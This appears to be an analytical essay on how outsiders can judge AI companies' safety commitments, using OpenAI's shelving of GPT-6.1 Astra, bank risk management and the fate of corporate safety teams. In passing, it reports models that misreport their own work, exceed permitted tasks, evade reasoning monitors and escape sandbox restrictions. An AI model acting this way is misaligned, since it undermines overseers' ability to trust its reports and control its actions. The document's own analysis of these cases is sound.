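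In December 2025 OpenAI said that it would set up a "Frontier Risk Council", an advisory group of experienced security practitioners who would work closely with its own teams, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. The company gave up some money and staff time, but no control over its releases, because the group only advises. Everyone could see the council's name, but whether OpenAI followed its advice is harder to see. A company that cared only about selling secure products would also want good security advice, so the announcement is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a safety problem that was expensive to fix.

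Publishing an embarrassing test result is better evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card that contained several. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. By publishing these findings, OpenAI gave its critics something to quote. A company with many bad results would suffer more from regularly publishing them than a company with few, and Spence's argument requires that difference.

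The harm to the company was modest, though. OpenAI released the model anyway, and in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. Many more people read launch posts than system cards. The company also chose which tests to run and describe.

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a separate branch of economic research going back to 1981 assumes that others can verify what a sender says, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie. A system card fits this assumption only where outsiders can repeat the tests. If outsiders know that a company ran a test but won't share the result, they have good reason to suspect that the result was bad.

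A company gives up more when it lets somebody else choose the tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and both published what they found. A rival has little reason to hide a competitor's failures. Still, both companies had agreed to the exercise, and neither had to repeat it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

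On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back. It had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* described the choice as one between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority.

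OpenAI gave up a launch at an awkward moment, the day before its annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, at token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation as the shelved one. OpenAI therefore lost a month or two of sales of an improved product. That is far less than the word "shelved" suggests, though still a real loss in a market where the leading model changes every few weeks.

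Outsiders knew about the decision but saw very little of the evidence behind it. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report didn't identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. Without the scores and the passing mark, outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI had set the mark in advance.

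An uncommitted company might have done the same, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, and the company had halted work with its most powerful models. Another incident just then would have hurt the company badly. Customers also dislike a model that misreports its own work, so the decision makes some sense as ordinary quality control.

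On the other hand, Free Press Journal called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and OpenAI could have released the model with a warning in its system card. If half of committed companies and a quarter of uncommitted ones would have shelved it in these circumstances, an assessor who thought it 50% likely that OpenAI was committed should move to 67%. These rates are guesses, but they make the decision much stronger evidence than naming a team and much weaker evidence than the 91% example. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by naming the two evaluations and publishing the shelved model's scores beside those of GPT-6.2 Astra.

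On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't releasing to the public because of its hacking abilities. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before others had similar tools. Outsiders learned far more about this decision than about OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reason for holding the model back was also an advertisement for it, because customers may be impressed by a model that is too powerful to release, as they wouldn't be by one that misreports what it has done.

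### Where the theory can mislead

Looking safe can be profitable. If customers pay more for a product they trust, even a company that cares only about money will spend on safety, so its spending won't reveal its motives. This weakens many signals, including Anthropic's, but not all of them, because the timing of the profit matters. A company benefits from publicity as soon as it makes an announcement. But if it can recover its money only by doing the work, as with reducible costs, the hope of profit is a reason to expect it to follow through. The assessor then has to ask how long safety will stay profitable, because a company acting for profit will probably stop the work once it isn't.

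A company can also make an expensive sacrifice that leaves its models no safer, just as Spence's applicants paid for an education that left them no more productive. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released instead, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was worse at mentioning known obstacles in those reports. thezvi argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the challenge grows with each model and the tests become more misleading. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about OpenAI's willingness to delay, not about the safety of GPT-6.2 Astra. Some sacrifices are evidence about both willingness and safety. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for research that runs code written by its models, which slows the research but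 makes an escape less likely.

Breaking a safety promise does less damage to a company's reputation when breaches become routine, partly because later ones may attract less press coverage. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) cited a report that Google had violated its 2023 commitment to publish reports on all significant new models. CDT also warned that companies will have stronger reasons to break such commitments as their models improve, because delaying a more capable model means losing more revenue. Since the penalty for breaking a promise can shrink as the incentive to break it grows, a promise that was credible in 2023 may no longer be credible.

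This is a good reason to estimate the penalty afresh for each promise, using what happened to the last company that broke a similar one. A promise that a company could break without penalty is weak evidence when made but stronger evidence when kept, because fear of punishment can't explain why the company kept it. Li (2026), an economist at Yale, studied a related problem in contracts, where one side may go back on its offer and only that side knows how tempted it will be. In Li's model, even the most reliable party does no better than if everyone knew it to be the least reliable kind, and only measures that improve the worst case help. AI promises are looser than contracts, but the result suggests that further assurances from trustworthy companies will achieve less than penalties, including legal ones, that would restrain an untrustworthy company.

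Finally, sincere companies can fail because their research doesn't work or a rival pushes them to move faster. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that even well-intentioned companies can't afford better practices while their competitors don't adopt them. If so, the cost to a committed company in the separating condition has risen above B, so the absence of a signal is weak evidence of bad intentions. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that cost.

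A broken promise is evidence that a company wasn't committed, though not proof. If committed companies break a certain kind of promise 20% of the time and uncommitted ones 80% of the time, a breach should lower an assessor's belief that the company was committed from 50% to 20%. If the promise was so difficult that the rates are 60% and 90%, that belief should fall only to 40%. The company's response can help distinguish a committed company from an uncommitted one. Reporting a failure before anyone else finds it is embarrassing and easy to avoid, so a company that does this gives outsiders some reason to think it was trying to keep its promise.

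## Checking a safety team's authority, resources and reporting line

An assessor learns more from what a safety team can do than from its name. Almost any company can announce a safety team, but a company that never meant to let anyone stop it won't readily let the team block a profitable launch.

Companies rarely answer all nine of the questions below, but outsiders can often piece together part of an answer.

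| Question | Where to look | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team have a written mandate? | Safety framework, job advertisements | A title and a general aim, with no decisions attached |
| Can it delay or block training or a release? | Safety framework, testimony, past delays | It advises, and executives can go ahead without giving a reason |
| Does it have its own budget and compute? | Announcements, testimony, former staff | It has to ask a research or product executive for each allocation |
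| How many people work for it? | Organisation announcements, job advertisements, former staff | The number is shrinking, or includes people whose main job is something else |
| To whom does its head report? | Organisation announcements, reports of internal memos | The executive whose launches the team judges, with no route to the board |
| Can it see unreleased models and incident records? | System cards, incident reports | It sees a finished model shortly before launch |
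| Can it publish its findings? | System cards, research papers, former staff | Executives can remove whatever they dislike |
| Who can dismiss its head? | Company rules, testimony | An executive whose decisions the team reviews, acting alone |
| What happens when its head leaves? | Organisation announcements, the length of any vacancy | The post lapses, or its duties scatter and nobody is in charge of them |

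The most important question is whether the safety team can block a release, and the first place to look for the answer is the company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It gives OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and recommends what to do next. But it gives OpenAI only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, still the joint highest mark on that criterion, because OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without the group.

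A safety team may never use its formal powers, so the best evidence of its authority is a case where it objected to a launch and the company delayed it. Zico Kolter testified that a committee of OpenAI's board twice asked for a delay, which is similar evidence about the board rather than a safety team. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear, because the head of safety explained the decision publicly but either the safety staff or the executives could have made it.

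Compute deserves its own question because senior staff can hold back a team's research without closing the team, as the Superalignment team's shortage of chips shows. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that shortage if former employees hadn't revealed it. Headcounts are easier to find but easy to misread. For example, a job advertisement could mean that the team is growing or that people are leaving.

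Access to incident records matters because the people who first see a warning sign may not recognize its significance, as happened with the OpenAI team that noticed agents messaging each other. Safety staff who could see records from the whole company would have had a better chance of connecting those messages with other signs. A system card can show which version of a model the testers had and for how long, but it is unlikely to list what the company refused to show its safety team.

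System cards are also limited evidence that a safety team has the right to publish. OpenAI released unflattering results about GPT-6.2 Astra, but we don't know whether its safety staff could have insisted on releasing them. Former staff also need to be free to speak. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic was the only company to promise not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

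A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss at will may object to one launch but will probably hesitate to object to five. If the board has to approve the dismissal, the chief executive must at least explain it to the board. Succession also matters because people can leave these jobs quickly, as Dylan Scandinaro's short time as OpenAI's head of preparedness shows.

### How a team can exist without affecting the work

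Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organisations might keep an office that barely influences what they do. Organisations set up the departments and programmes that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and money, and make the organisations more likely to survive, whether or not they work. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and better students even if it gets less teaching for each dollar it spends.

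An organisation's official structure eventually gets in the way of its work. Enforcing the rules strictly would expose how badly they fit what the organisation actually does, so it is easier to let the work depart from the official structure. The organisation keeps the office, leaves daily decisions to professionals, sets vague goals and avoids measuring results. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and illustrated the vague goals with hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients."

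They expected decoupling where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car for defects, but it is much harder to show that a school's graduates learned too little. Judging an AI model's safety is more like judging a school. A company can report how many tests it ran and how many experts it consulted without showing that its models became any safer.

All of this can happen without anybody lying. Meyer and Rowan argued that people inside and outside such organisations tend to assume good faith, and that committed staff often make things work informally. A safety team with little formal power may therefore have considerable influence, perhaps because researchers respect its leader. Anyone relying on the nine questions would underrate such a team. But unlike a written power, which passes to the next leader, this influence can disappear when the leader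 resigns.

The theory also predicts that organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper but differ in practice, so comparing organisation charts can be misleading. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their argument with schools, hospitals and businesses, but did not measure how common decoupling was. Their argument doesn't show whether a particular AI company's safety team is decoupled. One way to find out is to take the last few serious problems the team reported and check whether the company changed anything as a result.

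### Three lines of responsibility

Banks and airlines have a standard way of dividing up responsibility for risk, known as the three-lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could use it:

- The first line consists of the people who build the product and manage its risks. At an AI company these are research leads and product managers, and above them executives such as the chief technology officer.
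- The second line helps the first and also challenges it. It includes risk managers and compliance lawyers, and a chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

The first two lines are part of management, and the third is not.

The model assigns people to lines by what they do, so a "safety team" could belong to either of the first two. Engineers who train an AI system to refuse dangerous requests are helping to build it, which is first-line work. People who test whether the finished system is too dangerous to release are doing second-line work. If the same people do both, they are checking their own work. Schuett was also wary of giving second-line duties to a company's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely think of themselves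 as responsible for risk management.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) used "internal audit" specifically to mean a unit, independent of senior management, that tells the board whether the company's risk management works. Directors need such a unit because many of them work part-time and otherwise depend on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. It can also give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on how good the auditors are.

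In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance, including who can stop a release and who can override that person. Audits of models need scarce experts and go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper, and their findings should last longer because decision rights change less often.

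The idea is beginning to appear in regulation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks at AI companies yet go beyond particular models and security controls to cover how the whole company is run.

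Some critics of the three-lines model say it is slow and expensive, or that it gives people a false sense of security because everyone can assume another line will catch the problem. Others point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. In banks, risk staff have sometimes been so close to the people making money that they came to share their attitude to risk.

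There is also little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the risk itself may not have fallen.

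### What happened at banks with powerful risk managers

Banks provide better evidence on the narrower question of whether it helps to have a risk manager with real standing. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings to build an index of the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009.

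The index combines six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had at least one independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

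Ellul and Yerramilli then measured each bank's "tail risk", the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across all banks and years. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower, which would take the average bank from 4.7% to about 4.1%. This estimate compares each bank with itself over time. Comparing banks with each other gave a reduction of 5.4%.

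Banks that scored well on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The link between higher scores and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities disappeared once the researchers allowed for the biggest banks' especially large holdings.

In 1994 only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did, so outsiders could no longer use the title to tell the banks apart. The officer's rank and pay still varied, and in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks. As heads of safety become standard at AI companies, the title may likewise stop distinguishing one company from another.

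Strong risk managers may not have caused the lower risk. A bank's caution might lead it both to take fewer risks and to hire a powerful risk officer. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, but a bank that became more cautious might have made both changes at once.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fact that banks generally strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs, since a change in one bank's attitude to risk couldn't have caused the changes at the others. A higher index was still linked to lower tail risk. The method works only if the other banks' changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which is plausible but impossible to prove. They concluded that changing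 attitudes to risk probably explained some of the result but couldn't explain all of it.

They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power, merely to satisfy supervisors. If all banks did this, the index should have been unrelated to risk. But the study doesn't show which feature AI companies should copy. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, neither had a statistically significant link with tail risk.

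The result is also hard to apply to AI because Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses to a bank's own shareholders, who have good reason to want a risk officer who prevents them. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than the company's shareholders. An AI company therefore has less reason to give its risk officer power, and nobody could tell from daily share prices whether the officer was protecting the public.

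### Should safety be separate from research?

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) described Heidecke's exit as part of a larger leadership shake-up.

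One argument for a merger like this is that many safety problems arise during training, and the researchers doing the training are best placed to fix them. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, when the easiest remedy left is a filter on its answers. An executive who answers for both research and safety can also assign chips to safety work directly, and can't blame another department if the model turns out to be dangerous.

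The case against the merger is that the same executive now has to decide between a research goal and a safety objection. Glaese may be sincere about safety and still find it hard to delay a model her own researchers spent months building. Banks had this problem when their risk staff worked too closely with traders. Jan Leike's complaints on leaving OpenAI suggest that such pressure affected the company even when safety staff had their own team. A merger can also make neglect harder to see, since outsiders can notice when a company closes a safety team but not when researchers gradually spend less time on safety.

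Events at OpenAI in 2026 don't settle the matter. The company missed the first signs of its agents' escape under the old structure and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the new one. Both facts count somewhat in favour of the merger, or at least against the idea that it ended OpenAI's restraint. But political pressure might have led OpenAI to shelve the model under any structure. Stan also noted that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. The safety team may therefore not have been independent before the merger either.

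The three-lines model suggests a compromise, because the two sides are thinking of different parts of the job. Heidecke's work included alignment and rule-based rewards, which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules. That is first-line work, which makes sense to do alongside the rest of training. Heidecke also worked on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, which is second-line work and needs some distance from the people who want to release the model. OpenAI put the safety teams as a whole under Glaese. The merger would be easier to defend if OpenAI had kept the evaluators separate, or if it said publicly that Jain can take a disagreement with Glaese straight to the board's safety committee.

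### Six companies compared

The table below applies the questions to those who manage safety below board level at six companies. Most of the entries come from Stelling and colleagues, who scored what companies had published but did not investigate their practices. Some companies may have changed their arrangements since. Anthropic's row describes its policy before the third version, which removed its promise to pause on its own if necessary. OpenAI's reporting line is the one it adopted in July 2026. The White House accord should bring more changes by the end of December.

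"Not public" means the answer isn't in the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it. The company may still have a good arrangement that it hasn't disclosed. Google DeepMind, for example, has the lowest governance score of the six, but Schuett found that its parent company, Alphabet, appeared to have an internal audit function. Outsiders can't tell whether those auditors look at catastrophic risks from AI.

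The table has no column for several of the nine questions because every entry would be "not public". These include questions about the safety function's headcount and compute, its head's protection from dismissal, and the rules for succession. Anthropic comes closest to disclosing resources. Its Responsible Scaling Officer has to oversee whether the policy receives enough resources, but the policy gives no amounts.

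The last column shows the overall score for risk governance, which also covers boards, transparency and the treatment of whistleblowers. The median for all 12 companies was 20%. A company that adopted the best published practice of each of the others would score 75%, so companies could close most of these gaps with existing practices.

| Company | Who is responsible | Say over training and release | Reporting line | Internal audit of AI risk | Governance score |
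|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with written duties | Officer approves relevant decisions, alongside the chief executive | Officer and chief executive share decisions with the board; the officer's own superior is not public | Some independent review; no audit unit named | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | No executive risk officer named | Has a process for decisions; any safety veto is not public | Not public | Some governance review; reviewer not named | 12% |
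| Meta | A leadership team; no executive risk officer named | Has criteria for decisions; any safety veto is not public | Not public | Not public | 15% |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties; senior executives manage risks | Has criteria for decisions; any veto for the officer is not public | Not public | Company's internal audit covers the framework; depth unclear | 25% |
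| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, with written duties; a head of safety | Group advises; leaders can decide without it | Group advises OpenAI's leaders; safety teams report to the vice-president of research and safety | Not public | 35% |
| xAI | No executive risk officer named | Vague | No formal reporting to senior management described | Company reviews its own compliance; no independent audit | 16% |

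## Tracking what became of announced safety teams

A safety team with a clear mandate and a powerful head may be gone a year later. Companies tend to announce new teams prominently and close them quietly, so looking up what became of earlier teams helps in judging a new one.

The table covers ten employee teams, committees and councils at Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. "Still running" means OpenAI described the body as active in November 2026.

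| Team or body | Promised task | How long it lasted | Staff and work afterwards | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: external advisory council | Review Google's AI projects and plans | 26 March to 4 April 2019 (9 days) | Members were outsiders; Google said it would get outside opinions in other ways | The council couldn't work as Google wanted "in the current environment" |
| Microsoft: ethics and society team | Connect the company's AI principles to product design | 2020 or earlier to March 2023 (over 2 years) | Microsoft moved many staff to other teams, then laid off the rest | Praised the team and pointed to similar work elsewhere in the company |
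| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | Write the company's rules for AI | Outlived the ethics and society team | Continued | None needed |
| Meta: Responsible AI team | Find and reduce harms from Meta's AI | Closed November 2023 | Most staff moved to generative AI | Said it would keep investing in responsible AI |
| OpenAI: Superalignment | Solve alignment for superintelligence in four years | July 2023 to May 2024 (10 months) | About 25 remaining staff moved | Said it was redistributing the work |
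| OpenAI: Preparedness | Track and protect against catastrophic risks | October 2023 to July 2026 (33 months), or still running | Separate leaders for each type of risk | Denies closing it |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards for new models | Since December 2023 (35 months); still running | Continuing | None needed |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Oversee safety decisions for the board | Since May 2024 (30 months); still running | Continuing | None needed |
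| OpenAI: AGI Readiness | Prepare OpenAI and the world for AGI | Closed October 2024 | Staff and projects moved to several teams | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 (16 months) | Seven staff moved | Routine restructuring |

Google's council was the shortest-lived. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), Google hoped that a group of philosophers, engineers and policy experts would help it avoid scandals and employee protests. The council itself proved controversial, and Google ended it in a note added to the original announcement, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019).

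Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, but Microsoft moved them to other parts of the company and later eliminated what was left of the team, as Mackie (2023) reported in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* dates the team's closure to 6 March 2023. In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) quotes Microsoft thanking the team for its "trailblazing work". Mackie, citing the newsletter Platformer, attributed the cuts to Microsoft's wish to get OpenAI's models to customers faster.

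### How long a team usually lasts

Four of these bodies have undoubtedly closed and have a known lifespan, or at least a known minimum. They lasted nine days, 10 months, 16 months and more than two years, a median of 13 months. The median is a poor guide to how long a new team will last because it leaves out every team that is still running.

Adding Preparedness and OpenAI's two committees makes seven bodies. Four of the seven lasted, or have already lasted, more than two years, so the median is also more than two years. This is true whether or not OpenAI has closed Preparedness, which was 33 months old when it reportedly ended. Neither median includes the three bodies without a start date in the table. With so few cases, one more long-lived team among the closures would raise their median from 13 months to 16.

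Selective news coverage distorts these figures more than the arithmetic does. For example, companies might have 20 safety teams and close five of them. If journalists report all five closures but write about only three of the 15 surviving teams, readers will think that five of eight teams, or 63%, closed, when the true figure is 25%. Google DeepMind had a technical safety team by 2018 and still had one in 2025, but newspapers would not report that. Anthropic's alignment science group did make the news in September 2026, when its lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed with a colleague who had just resigned.

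Observers can also wrongly assume that a body is still active, because it can lapse without anyone announcing it. In 2025 OpenAI set up an eight-person council to advise it on protecting users' wellbeing, according to Rogelberg, and announced the Frontier Risk Council on security. Outsiders cannot tell whether a council that meets in private is still meeting.

The table also cannot show whether OpenAI closes teams more readily than its rivals. Six of the ten rows are about OpenAI, partly because it reorganises often and partly because journalists watch it closely.

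A fairer test would start with a list of new teams and follow all of them. Six companies agreed under the White House accord to form internal teams by 31 December 2026, and these would be good teams to follow. An assessor could record each team's head, size and task in January 2027 and check them every year, whether or not anything made the news. Microsoft's superintelligence team wouldn't belong on the list because its main job is to build models, although the company promised AI that would stay under human control when it announced the team in November 2025.

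### Whether the work ended, moved or changed its name

When a company closes a team, it usually says the work will continue elsewhere. To check this, an assessor can pick something the old team produced, such as a particular test, and find out who produces it now and whether they have time for it alongside their other duties.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and its ethics and society team helped designers apply them to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that, according to current and former employees, closing the team left nobody dedicated to helping designers apply the rules. Microsoft could still truthfully say that it had people working on responsible AI.

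The AGI Readiness team's work is harder to trace. The team had devised OpenAI's five stages of AI progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*. Miles Brundage, who ran the team, revealed its closure in October 2024 when he announced his resignation. Its economists went to work for OpenAI's chief economist, and the rest of the staff joined other teams. Brundage told colleagues he was transferring some projects to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building.

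Little more than a year later, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". A spokesperson said they would do similar work in their new roles and called the change routine for a fast-growing company, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). By August, Achiam had left OpenAI as well. Finding out what became of the AGI Readiness projects would therefore mean following them through two closures and the departure of both leaders.

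OpenAI may not have lost much safety work when it closed Mission Alignment, despite the team's name. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Çıtak also mentioned the aim of making AI follow human intent in high-stakes situations, but a group of seven people that spent much of its time explaining the mission can't have done much of that work. An assessor who treated the team as equal to Superalignment would overstate the loss.

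Work can seem to have been dropped when it has only been renamed. In 2023 OpenAI said that its new Preparedness team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It published the policy that December under a different title, the Preparedness Framework.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in late October 2023, as Das (2023) reported in *AI's DEFCON Team*. OpenAI said the team would "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves. The framework that followed in December also set up the Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary of *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

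The team's first head, Aleksander Madry of MIT, led it for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By April 2025 Candela had also stepped down to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team, which the public learned from his LinkedIn page. A spokesperson then said that the Safety Advisory Group now handled all governance and that several teams shared the preparedness work.

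OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a new head to lead the technical side of the framework from within the Safety Systems organisation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, about ten months after Candela left.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Greg Brockman defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

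On 18 August OpenAI denied the report, saying its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised and rewrote its story as *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), according to which the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head. TNW added the denial above its original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

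In both accounts, different people lead the work on each type of risk, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro moved to another job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI is right that the team exists if the specialists share staff and plan their work together, but "disbanded" is a fair description if they work separately and have only a boss in common.

Brockman's defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the head changed, since removing one person doesn't integrate anything, but he may have been talking about the wider reorganisation in July. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams, so the team may have been loosely organised long before the Financial Times wrote about it.

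The work clearly continued. On 7 August, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company announced that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating in September. The August post doesn't name the people who made the decision, so it's unclear from the post whether a Preparedness team was involved.

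OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing how many people worked on preparedness in June and in September, whom they reported to and what other duties they had. Outsiders could work out some of this from job advertisements and employees' online profiles. It would be even more useful to know who can declare that a model has reached a Critical threshold. Somebody also has to combine the separate assessments, because a model that is good at both hacking and improving itself may be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude alone.

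TNW proposed instead judging OpenAI by whether it announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. This test would show how open the company is, but a company with no Preparedness team could pass it. The result was mixed when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, since a newspaper broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it.

The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI has kept the work going but lost the only person below Jain who was responsible for all of it. This change matters, but it is smaller than the headlines suggested.

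### What a resignation is evidence of

Outsiders often learn about a team's troubles from people who leave. Brundage resigned after more than six years at OpenAI, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He also said OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't disagree. His opinion was informed, since he had been senior adviser on the subject and had told executives and the board what he thought was missing.

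His other remarks were mild. He wanted more independence and found the company's limits on publishing too tight, but still called OpenAI an exciting place to work. He may have had few complaints, or may have wanted to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from working there.

Friendly farewells are especially hard to interpret if the company can punish criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned. That month, both leaders of the Superalignment team left within days of each other. Jan Leike criticised the company harshly, while Ilya Sutskever said he was "confident" that it would build safe AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever may have meant it, but where such agreements exist, outsiders should give more weight to criticism than to praise, because critics could lose a lot of money by speaking.

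Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He moved to safety research only a week before resigning, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He was therefore well placed to describe how hard the companies were racing and what his colleagues feared, but he had little time to observe Anthropic's safety work.

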